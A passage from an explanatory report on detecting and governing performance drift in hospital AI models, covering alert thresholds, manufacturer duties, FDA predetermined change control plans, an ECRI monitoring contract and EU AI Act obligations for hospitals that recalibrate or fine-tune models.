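The paper recommends setting a warning threshold and a higher action threshold in advance, but gives no universal numbers. The acceptable loss of performance depends on the use: a screening programme might tolerate more false alarms, whereas a small rise in missed cases could be dangerous in triage. This is sensible, though it means two hospitals could see the same drift and make different decisions. The paper also recommends that hospitals examine unexpected improvements, and notes that drift with little clinical effect can still breach equality or data protection law if it disadvantages a particular group.

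It places the main responsibility for monitoring on the manufacturer or software provider. Regulators generally enforce the manufacturer's duties through audits and surveillance requirements rather than watching individual models themselves. This works better for a commercial product than for a model a hospital has fine-tuned itself, because the hospital may be the only party that knows what changed.

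### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, changing an authorised device may require a new application from the manufacturer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows predetermined change control plans to make routine updates easier. It finalised its guidance for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued another final version in August 2025.

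According to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan has three parts: the intended modifications; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, although other changes may still require one. Rotalinti and colleagues add that a plan includes a way to reverse updates that worsen performance.

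Recalibration seems well suited to such a plan. A manufacturer could specify that it will adjust two numbers at each hospital once the hospital has 100 outcomes, and keep the old version unless the new one does better on patients not used in the adjustment. Open-ended fine-tuning is harder to describe in advance, since the result depends on data nobody has seen. The guidance is for manufacturers, so a hospital that wants to refit a commercial model should ask the supplier whether its plan allows this.

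The FDA is also looking for better ways to monitor devices after they reach hospitals. Schabacker said on November 18, 2026 that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a framework for measuring the performance of AI devices over time, and that it was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, budget or list of participants, so the programme is not yet a working surveillance system. ECRI has also begun to receive reports of AI problems through its existing network for reporting device problems. Such reports are good for catching obvious failures but are less likely to catch a gradual rise in missed cases, because each missed case looks like an ordinary mistake.

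In the European Union, AI used as a medical device is likely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. Rotalinti and colleagues expected the Act's requirements to phase in through August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, and the earlier one to a separate list of uses that includes emergency patient triage. Existing medical device law applies in the meantime.

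Under Article 26 of the Act, a hospital using a high-risk system will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Article 25 matters more to a hospital that fine-tunes, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's much heavier duties. Changes that the original provider planned and had assessed in advance don't count as substantial, so a hospital has a strong reason to agree on local recalibration or fine-tuning with the supplier before it buys the model.
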